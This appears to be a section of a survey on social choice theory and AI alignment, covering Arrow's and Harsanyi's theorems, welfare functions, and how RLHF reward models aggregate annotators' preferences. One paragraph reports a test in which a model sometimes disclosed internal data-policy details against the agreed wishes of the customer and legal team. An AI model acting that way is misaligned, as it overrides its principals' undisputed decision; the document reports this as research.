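The formula of Yang and colleagues and the measures of Sourbut and colleagues both treat a group's welfare as a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute a broader assumption behind much work on alignment, that a system is aligned with several people if it maximises their combined preferences. The many ways of combining preferences can lead to different recommendations, even if everyone reports their preferences honestly. People may also have reasons to misreport them.

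### Majority voting and Arrow's theorem

Suppose the firm's assistant has spare computing time each night, and three people rank the tasks it could do.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Parcels | Reports | Meetings |
| **Ben** | Reports | Meetings | Parcels |
| **Cara** | Meetings | Parcels | Reports |

Ann and Cara prefer parcels to reports, Ann and Ben prefer reports to meetings, and Ben and Cara prefer meetings to parcels. Every task therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a majority cycle. If the firm puts two tasks to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third task always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

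Cycles can be uncommon. If each of three voters is equally likely to hold any ranking of three options, a cycle arises in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Cycles are more likely with more options.

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With at least three options and a finite group of two or more voters, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of these conditions. The last column gives a rule that breaks only the condition in its row.

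| Condition | Meaning | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted preferences | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting, used only where cycles cannot occur |
| Coherence | The result is a ranking, with no cycles | Majority voting between each pair |
| Unanimity | If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group | A fixed ranking that ignores everybody |
| Independence | The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y | The Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking |
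| No dictator | There is nobody whose preferences the group always adopts | Copying Ann's ranking |

The proof is about which sets of voters can determine the group's ranking. A set is decisive for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever everyone in the set does, even if all other voters disagree. By unanimity, the set of all voters is decisive for every pair.

A set of voters that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair. Suppose the set is decisive for x over y, and take a third option, z. Let every member rank x first, y second and z third, while everyone else puts y first. The group must rank x above y because the set is decisive, and y above z because everyone does, so coherence requires it to rank x above z. The other voters can order x and z either way, and by independence the group's ranking of x and z depends only on how voters order those two. The set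 is therefore decisive for x over z as well. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

We can split a decisive set into two parts, giving the first part Ann's ranking, the second part Ben's, and everyone outside the set Cara's. Both parts prefer reports to meetings, so the group does too. If the group also ranks parcels above meetings, the first part prevails against everyone else. Otherwise, the group must rank reports above parcels, which only the second part prefers. Either way, a smaller set is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

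One way out is to drop the requirement of unrestricted preferences. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing how much the assistant may spend without asking, and their favourite limits are £50, £100 and £500. If each of them likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, £100 beats any other limit in a majority vote. More generally, the middle voter's favourite wins. The nightly tasks can't be ordered this way, because each is somebody's last choice, and the middle option in such an order would be nobody's last choice.

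Another way around Arrow's result is to count how strongly people feel, which means giving up his version of independence. Suppose Ann rates parcels, reports and meetings at 10, 6 and 0, Ben at 0, 10 and 2, and Cara at 3, 0 and 10. The totals are 13, 16 and 12, so reports win. But adding the ratings requires a common scale, as with the two cars. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if people report utilities that can't be compared from one person to another.

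A third escape is randomness, which gives up the requirement that the same preferences always produce the same group ranking. The firm could draw one of the three names and adopt that person's ranking. Nobody is a dictator before the draw, but an option everyone ranks second can never win. More complex methods, such as maximal lotteries, set the odds by comparing majorities.

Arrow's theorem rules out any rule that meets all five of its conditions using rankings alone. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that no logically coherent definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. This doesn't follow, because a sum of comparable utilities is consistent and has no dictator, and whether it is fair is a moral question that the theorem doesn't address.

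### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It has four premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- The group's ranking has the same form.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.
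- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices. If the group also prefers whatever some members prefer and none oppose, the weights can all be positive.

To see why, consider a coin toss between two outcomes. Each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, and the same is true for the group. By the third premise, the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. A function that always turns the halfway point between two inputs into the halfway point between their outputs has to be a weighted sum.

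The theorem does not determine the weights or the scale of each person's utilities, so someone still has to decide how to compare Ann's gains with Ben's, as in the example of the plane seat.

Sen objected that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose Ann would rather have £40 for certain than an even chance of £100 or nothing. Perhaps the first £40 would improve her life more than the next £60, or perhaps she just dislikes risk. In the second case, adding her utilities to Ben's doesn't give their total well-being. Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take for something are evidence of how much it matters to them. This is plausible for many choices, but we still can't tell whether Ann's willingness to take a risk means the same as Ben's. A more modest defence is that the theorem still restricts the form of the group's objective,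 whatever the utilities measure.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that groups should rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose a seat is worth 1 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and their utilities count equally. The total is 1 whether Ann gets it, Ben gets it, or they toss a coin, so the group must be indifferent among the three options. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both of them a chance.

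Harsanyi answered that drawing lots can prevent favouritism, but that this is a practical benefit of the procedure. Others reply that "Ben goes without after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben goes without because an official chose Ann", so the group can value them differently and still maximise expected utility. But if outcomes can include anything about how they came about, the premise hardly rules anything out. Defenders of Harsanyi can also ask why the group shouldn't toss again after Ann wins, if tossing is better than giving her the seat. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ben has already had his chance.

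### The sum, the product and the minimum

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one number for the group. Common choices are the sum, the product (known as Nash welfare), and the minimum, which is the utility of the worst-off person. Here are three plans for sharing the assistant's time between Ann and Ben.

| Plan | Ann | Ben | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
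| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Plan 1 has the highest sum, Plan 2 the highest product and Plan 3 the highest minimum. All three plans are Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality can't be used to choose between them. A point adds the same amount to the sum whoever gets it. The product depends on proportional changes, so moving from Plan 1 to Plan 2 raises it because Ann's utility falls by 30% but Ben's triples. Ann's loss doesn't affect the minimum as long as she remains at least as well off as Ben.

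These rules also need different information. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, the sum is highest for Plan 3 and the minimum for Plan 1, but the product is still highest for Plan 2. So the product doesn't require a common unit, but it does require a meaningful zero, such as what each person would get if they failed to agree. If we instead add 10 to all of Ben's utilities, Plan 1 has the highest product, but the order of the sums doesn't change.

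The product and the minimum both conflict with Harsanyi's premises, in a way that depends on when we apply them. If we apply them to Ann's and Ben's expected utilities, they favour tossing a coin for the seat, since the toss gives each of them ½, while giving the seat to either one outright leaves the other with 0. This agrees with Diamond, but the group no longer maximises expected utility. If we apply them to the final outcomes, they can reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose Ann and Ben can each have 4 for certain, or toss a coin for a prize worth 10 to whoever wins it. Both prefer the toss, which is worth 5 to each of them on average, but the product and the minimum favour the certain option because the toss always leaves one of them with 0.

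In large groups, maximising the sum can justify a severe loss to one person if enough others gain a little, while maximising the minimum can justify severe losses to thousands of people for a tiny gain to whoever is worst off. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose maximising the sum subject to limits on the harm to any individual or group. They show that if people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, this becomes linear optimisation over a convex set of possible impacts, for which there are standard methods. In the table, requiring at least 2 for each person would rule out Plan 1 and select Plan 2, while requiring at least 4 would select Plan 3. Someone has to choose the limit, and that choice largely determines which plan is selected.

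### Principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two principals who own a machine together but disagree about what it will observe. Before it starts, they choose a policy, which specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. They want a policy that is Pareto-optimal when each principal judges it by their own beliefs.

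Such a policy maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some pair of weights, where E₁ is an expectation based on the first principal's beliefs and E₂ one based on the second's. Each expectation is an average over everything the machine might observe, and the two principals assign different probabilities to those observations. Once the machine has observed an event *o*, it should maximise the part of the sum that concerns *o*:

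w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two principals gave to the event beforehand. In effect, each principal's weight has been multiplied by the probability it gave.

Suppose two principals start with weights of 0.5 each, and the first gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.3. If the event happens, multiplying each weight by that principal's probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing by their total of 0.6 gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the products are 0.05 and 0.35, and the new weights are 0.125 and 0.875. If two such events both happen, with the same predictions each time, the first principal's weight rises to 0.9.

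The weights change by the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise beliefs given new evidence. But here the principal who predicts better gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its forecasts. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour, but if the robot gives all the cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from an even split. A robot that gives fixed weights to their preferences can't do this. With equal weights, for example, it would split the cake whatever the colour.

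Alice and Bob can both be this enthusiastic only if at least one of them is wrong. Their expectations add up to 54, but no division of the cake is worth more than 40 in total, and giving it all to one person is worth only 30, whatever its colour. Anyone who gave Alice and Bob equal weight and held a single set of beliefs would therefore split the cake. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and it is a good reason to doubt that a group should always choose what all its members expect to be best for themselves.

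The loser may also reject the deal afterwards. If the cake looks red, Bob gets 0 when an even split would have given him 20, and he no longer holds the belief that made the bet attractive. If the machine makes many decisions, a bad forecast on one subject would also reduce his influence over unrelated decisions. If the principals are countries, a new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's bet. On the other hand, Bob knew the risk and would have kept the cake had it looked green. If losers could back out, nobody could offer the bet, so the deal needs some way to bind both parties.

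Critch and Russell (2017) stress in *Servant of Many Masters* that the result assumes the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Usually, another person's confidence is evidence. If Bob learned that Alice had already seen the cake, he would change his mind and they would have nothing to bet on. Critch also notes that Pareto-optimality alone is too weak to settle a negotiation, because a machine that served only Alice would satisfy it.

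### Who counts as a principal

All these methods start with a list of people, and changing the list can matter more than changing the method. Suppose the three plans for the assistant's time also affect Cara, who gets 1 from Plan 1, 1 from Plan 2 and 6 from Plan 3. The sums are now 12, 11 and 14, the products are 10, 21 and 96, and the minimums are 1, 1 and 4. The choice of welfare function mattered when only Ann and Ben counted, but with Cara included, all three functions favour Plan 3.

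A vote on whose preferences count requires a prior decision about who may vote. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, therefore holds that social choice theory seems unable to resolve the deeper questions of who has standing, how to measure their views and how to combine them.

LaCroix counts the people a system affects among its possible principals, and points to predictive policing, where the communities most affected by a system's errors have the least access to the means of correcting it. Including everyone affected would help, but there would be very many principals, some with far more at stake than others. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that treating everyone identically may therefore be wrong. Identical treatment is also too weak a requirement, because a system that ignores everyone meets it. The paper also considers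 a participation condition, which protects people from being made worse off by stating their preferences.

People can have their interests counted without having a say. A hospital's AI system, for example, should take account of infants, though they can't vote on its objectives. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether affected people or experts in ethics should decide what AI is aligned to. They distinguish two arguments for democratic decisions, that they have better results and that they prevent illegitimate authority. The argument about results depends on evidence, which could favour experts in some cases. If the concern is illegitimate authority, affected people would have a reason to object even if experts chose well on their behalf.

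### Can one system be fair to everyone?

Several papers published in 2026 argue that a single system can't be aligned with all its stakeholders. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, state that fair alignment of this kind is impossible, citing a manuscript by Henselmans and others, *Unified AI Alignment Is Impossible*. They allow one exception, when the stakeholders all want the same thing and everyone with authority permits it, since no paradox like Sen's can then prevent fair aggregation.

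Sen's paradox, also from 1970, is a conflict between unanimous preferences and personal freedom. Suppose there is one place on a public-speaking course. Ann would most like nobody to go, but she would rather go herself than see Ben become even more talkative. Ben would most like Ann to go, then himself, then nobody. If each decides about their own attendance, the collective ranking must put nobody going above Ann going, and Ben going above nobody going. But both prefer Ann going to Ben going, so respecting their shared preference as well creates a cycle.

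If the impossibility claim rests on this paradox, as the exception suggests, it is weaker than it sounds. The paradox shows that no rule can respect both unanimity and personal freedom for every possible set of preferences, not that the two conflict whenever people disagree. If Ben most wanted to go himself, he and Ann would still disagree, but the group could rank Ben going above nobody going, and nobody going above Ann going, without violating either principle. Full agreement is therefore sufficient to avoid the paradox but not necessary. Even when the paradox arises, Ann might agree to go on condition that Ben stays away, an outcome both prefer to the result of deciding separately.

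Libert and colleagues also tested what models do when everyone agrees. They gave nine models, since succeeded by newer ones, three dilemmas and then added information that made one option acceptable to every stakeholder and authority. In one case, a financial company's assistant could disclose details of its data policy or send a customer a link. GPT-5.4 consistently chose the agreed option, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only about 72% of the time. It sometimes chose to disclose the details even though the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. Three dilemmas are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a system can fail to carry out a collective decision that nobody disputes.

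Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mission Impossible* that no system can satisfy everyone. In their account, each group judges every action in a given situation either acceptable or unacceptable, and a universally aligned system may choose only actions that every group accepts. They assume that the groups' judgements are internally consistent, that one group accepts some action that another rejects, and that the system may choose only actions that at least one group accepts.

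These assumptions aren't enough to establish the conclusion. If one group accepts actions *a* and *b* and another accepts only *b*, they disagree about *a*, but a system that chooses *b* satisfies both. The conclusion requires the stronger assumption that no action is acceptable to all the groups, which makes it true by definition. How often groups have no mutually acceptable action is an empirical question.

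A second result concerns groups that each accept only one action, a different one for each group. Habib and colleagues argue that the system with the highest welfare will choose among these actions with equal probability, and so will sometimes do what each group finds unacceptable. They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem here, but it concerns incentives to misreport preferences. Every action satisfies exactly one group, so if welfare is the number of satisfied groups, equal probabilities do no better than always choosing the same action. Equal probabilities are best if welfare is the product or the minimum of the groups' chances of being satisfied. This again raises Diamond's question of whether such a lottery fails everyone or treats everyone fairly.

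They also consider groups that can partly accept an action. Each group gives its favourite a score of 1 and every other action a low score, ε, and is satisfied if the average score is at least τ. With *N* groups and equal probabilities, the average is

ε + (1 − ε)/N

Suppose each group has a different favourite action. It scores that action at 1 and every other action at 0.2, and it needs an average score of at least 0.6 to be satisfied. If the system chooses each favourite equally often, two groups are just satisfied, but three groups average only about 0.47 each. Adding more groups lowers the average further. But the assumption that every group gives a low score to everything except its favourite rules out compromises. If all three groups scored another action at 0.7, the system could choose it every time and satisfy them all.

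When no such compromise exists, one alternative is to give each group its own system. This works well if the groups want different things for themselves, such as answers in different styles, but it doesn't remove the conflict when they have to share one result. In the earthquake example, the charity and the two governments had separate agents and still had to agree on where the first plane would land.

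## How training on human feedback combines people's preferences

Developers usually train one language model for everyone, using judgements from people who disagree about how it should behave. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. Developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

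When annotators want different things, the reward model is an aggregation rule that turns their preferences into one score per answer. If they all wanted the same thing, their disagreements would just be mistakes, and the scores would estimate how good each answer is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which aggregation rule reward models use and how it can fail.

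### The voting rule inside the reward model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If answers y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), it predicts that a randomly chosen annotator will prefer y with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of

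log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

Suppose there is unlimited data, annotators compare all pairs equally often, and training can set each answer's score independently. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Raising r(y) lowers the loss as long as y wins more often than the scores predict. At the minimum, the predicted and actual win rates must therefore be equal on average:

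average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

Both averages include y itself, which counts as a tie. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random alternative. The left-hand side applies the same strictly increasing function to every answer's reward r(y). So an answer with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward.

Here is an example with five annotators and three answers.

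| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three annotators** | a | b | c |
| **Two annotators** | b | c | a |

With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, a gets 6 points, b gets 7 and c gets 2. The reward model therefore ranks b highest, although three of the five annotators prefer a to b. The scores that minimise the loss are about 1.24 for a, 1.55 for b and 0 for c. These scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer b to a, but only 40% do. They match each answer's average win rate exactly, but no three scores can match all the pairwise results.

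Choosing b may be reasonable, since two annotators think a is the worst answer and nobody thinks that of b. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers, which critics say rewards blandness. But a developer can change the rule without meaning to. Many replace the annotators' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which produces the Copeland rule. This rule ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, and it selects a in the example.

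The next stage of training can amplify small differences between scores. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer y by e^(k·r(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where k is larger when the penalty for changing the model is weaker. If the model was equally likely to give a or b before this stage, b becomes about 1.4 times as likely as a when k is 1, and 21 times as likely when k is 10. In the second case, three of the five annotators would rarely see the answer they prefer.

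### Near-duplicate answers

Suppose we now add a′, a near-copy of a that every annotator ranks just below it. First place is now worth 3 points, and the new totals are 11 for a, 9 for b, 6 for a′ and 4 for c, so a wins. No annotator has changed how they rank a, b and c, but a gains five points from being ranked above its copy, while b gains only two.

The answers that annotators compare usually come from a language model, which may phrase the same answer in many ways. The number of versions depends on how the developer sampled them, not on what people want. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, under standard reward training, adding a near-copy of an answer can substantially change the scores.

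They address this by giving each answer a weight and multiplying the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies divide a region between them. In one example, an answer at the corner of a square has a weight of 0.375. When they add a near-copy, the two have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, and the other answers' weights hardly change.

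The proof assumes that people's choices change gradually as answers change, so they should be almost evenly split between an answer and a very close copy. In the example above, however, all five prefer a to a′, so a would still win if the two shared one answer's weight. Suppose instead that there are three copies of a and annotators are evenly split between any two versions of a. Without weights, each version of a gets 13.5 points and b gets 13. If the four versions share one answer's weight, each gets 3 points against b, 3 against c and 2.5 against the versions of a (counting itself as a tie), for a total of 8.5. By the same method, b gets 2 + 5 + 2.5 = 9.5, so b wins, as it did before there were any copies.

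Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions focused on romance scored highest on the original data, but those about art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the average scores for the three topics hardly changed. The test shows that near-copies can change which answers a reward model scores highest, but it is little evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers constructed the data to contain them. The method also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" might be rated as similar but mean opposite things.

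### Overruling a unanimous preference

Real reward models have to score answers that no annotator has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the text using shared parameters. This means they can't set each answer's score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) proves that this constraint can make a model reverse a preference that every annotator holds.

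They study linear rewards, in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A version of their construction uses two features, which we call detail and courtesy, measured relative to answer c.

| Answer | Detail | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Three of the five annotators mainly want courtesy but also like detail, so they value an answer at 0.25 × detail + courtesy. The other two dislike detail and don't care about courtesy. All five prefer answer c′ to answer c. The first three prefer it because it is more courteous, and the other two because it is less detailed.

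If all five compare every pair, Bradley–Terry training gives detail a weight of about 0.22 and courtesy about 0.09. So c′ scores about −0.02 and c scores 0, even though all five prefer c′. Among the other 14 pairs, whenever the two answers differ in detail, the majority prefers the more detailed one, so training gives detail a positive weight. With only two weights to adjust, training can't put c′ above c without predicting some of those other comparisons less well. If each answer had its own score, c′ could move above c without changing any other answer's score.

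The theorem covers a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended it to richer reward models in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. The theorem shows only that such failures are possible for some answers and annotators, not that they are common, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. In practice, developers often train the features along with the weights, which gives the model more freedom than it has in the example.

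Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids the problem. It allows only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that these rankings can put first, it picks the one that beats the most others in majority votes, then fills the remaining places in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another algorithm. On both synthetic and real data, this algorithm violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than linear Bradley–Terry training did.

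### How much welfare can be lost

Even a perfect record of who prefers which answer doesn't reveal how much each person cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They put everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1 and define distortion as

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility after training)

A method's distortion measures its worst result over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means people get half of what they could have had in the worst case.

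The limits depend on a parameter β that measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. Someone whose utilities for x and y are u(x) and u(y) chooses x with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). If β is near 0, choices are almost random. If β is very large, people almost always choose the option they prefer, even when they barely care, so their choices show which option they prefer but not by how much.

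To see why some loss is unavoidable, let β be 5 and suppose a fifth of people value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. The first group chooses a over another answer 99% of the time, and the second group does so 38% of the time, so together they choose a almost exactly half the time. The other answers are also tied with one another, so the data provide no basis for favouring any answer. But a has an average utility of 0.2, and the others have only 0.08. If there are many answers, a method that cannot tell them apart will usually choose one other than a and get only 40% of the available utility. This happens because the first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second group's but moves the probability of choosing a only about four times as far from 50%.

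Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. If there is no penalty for changing the model, standard reward training always picks the answer with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then at most D(β)², and at least about β when β is large.

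| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0.1 more | Best possible guarantee, D(β) | Upper limit for standard training, D(β)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The penalty can make the worst case much worse. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer c that the language model itself rarely gives. The scores of a and b then mostly reflect how often people prefer each one to c. If the penalty prevents the model from giving c more often, it has to choose between a and b using scores that contain little information about which one people prefer. Gölz and colleagues construct cases like this in which distortion grows exponentially with β.

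Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential growth to the mismatch between the answers in the data and those the model gives. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. When people compare answers drawn from the model itself, this method's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. When the answers come from elsewhere, the limit on distortion in a representative case is also multiplied by the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can therefore avoid the worst results by collecting comparisons of answers that their own model is likely to give.

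### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Giving each answer a single score always produces a ranking, even if the majority's preferences form a cycle, as they did for the assistant's nightly tasks. An alternative is to choose the probability of giving each answer. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set can beat. If one answer is drawn from the maximal lottery and another from any rival lottery, a randomly chosen annotator will prefer the first at least half the time.

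In the example with five annotators, a beats both b and c in a majority vote, so the maximal lottery always gives a. Now suppose 60% prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. The maximal lottery then gives a with probability 4/7, b with 1/7 and c with 2/7. Answer a wins exactly half the time against this mixture, because it gains as much against b as it loses against c. The same is true of b and c, so no answer beats the mixture.

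Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It trains a model to predict which of two answers annotators will prefer, without scoring each answer separately, so the predictions can contain cycles. Two versions of the language model then compete in a game to give the answer annotators would prefer. With a fixed list of answers and no penalty for changing the model, the game's Nash equilibrium is the maximal lottery. A language model has too many possible answers for developers to solve the game directly, so they train it against versions of itself to approach the equilibrium.

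Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, D(β), with or without the penalty. The proof starts from the fact that the equilibrium wins at least half the time on average against every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. If u and v are a person's utilities for the two answers, then

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

The left-hand side is the first answer's chance of winning, minus one half. If the first answer comes from the equilibrium and the second from the best alternative, the left-hand side can't be negative when averaged over people and answers, so the right-hand side can't be either. The best average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times what Nash learning achieves, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D(β).

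This guarantee is about the average person and may do little for a minority. If 51% of people prefer the same answer to every other and there is no penalty, Nash learning gives everyone that answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies systems that know something about each user and can give different people different answers. This is difficult because groups overlap. Someone may be both over 60 and a coffee expert, and these groups may prefer different things. The paper's method keeps a lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. With enough data, it offers every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

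Brodkey and colleagues tested the methods on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The methods received one simulated comparison per person, and the results were calculated from other people's ratings. Each group's distortion measures how the method performs relative to the best single lottery for that group.

| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffees | Worst group's distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
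| Group-aware method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chances for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The last column comes from a second test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. In both tests, the simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory gives no guarantee, yet the losses were modest, so the worst cases may be far from typical. The worst-off coffee group also did better under equal chances than under Nash learning. But the tests had only four or six options, all the lotteries were fairly close to equal chances, and neither test involved training a language model.

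### What a second comparison reveals

Suppose half of the annotators choose a short answer over a long one. They might all be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer short answers and the other half long ones. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases.

A second comparison can show whether annotators are indifferent to length or divided over it. Suppose each annotator chooses between a short and a long answer for each of two questions. About half will choose one short answer and one long one if they are indifferent, but almost all will choose the same length both times if they are strongly divided.

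Halpern and colleagues describe recent proofs that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out which types of people there are and how common each is. One comparison per annotator is not enough, even under those assumptions. With that information, a developer could maximise the product or the minimum of people's utilities instead of the sum. Asking people to choose the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, can also reveal more about their preferences.

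The developer has to keep track of which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons don't improve the worst case for the Borda rule or maximal lotteries, two rules that pool everyone's choices. The same is true of any rule that rarely chooses an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer.

### Choosing a model by its impact on each person

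After estimating each person's preferences, a developer still has to find a model that serves those people well. Optimising the model's parameters directly is difficult because people's welfare isn't a linear function of them. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues simplified the problem by optimising over impacts instead, assuming that utilities are linear in an answer's features.

They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two answers. For each choice, let α be the list of differences between the two answers' features, and let p be the probability that the model chooses the first. The model's impact is

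ψ = average over choices of α × (p − ½)

The vector ψ lists how far the model moves each feature from what random choices would give. If θₙ lists how much person *n* values each feature, the model changes that person's welfare by θₙ · ψ relative to random choices. This is the sum of each value multiplied by the corresponding impact. So ψ is all we need to know about the model to calculate its effect on everyone's welfare.

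The best impact is easy to find because total welfare is linear in the impact ψ and any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. We can then find model parameters that produce the best impact, or come as close to it as we like. To maximise total welfare, the model should make every choice as someone with the weighted average of everybody's preferences would. A limit on the harm to any person adds one more linear condition.

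For example, suppose half of a model's choices are between answers that differ by one unit of detail, and the other half are between answers that differ by one unit of courtesy. Ann values a unit of detail at 4, while Ben values it at −2. Both value a unit of courtesy at 1.

| Method | Chooses more detail | Chooses more courtesy | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
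| Same, but harm nobody | 75% | 100% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Let Ann or Ben decide at random | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Standard reward training | 55% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The last row illustrates another of their findings. If the training data contain the same mix of choices that the model will face in use, training on pooled comparisons has the same effect as picking a random annotator for each choice and copying what they would choose, including their mistakes. Ann cares twice as much about detail as Ben does, but this barely affects the outcome because each of them already chooses the answer they prefer most of the time. The finding applies to the choices predicted by the fitted scores, and stronger optimisation would make the model choose the higher-scoring answer more often. The finding also means that a developer who recruits annotators is deciding how much weight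 different people get, whether or not it intends to.

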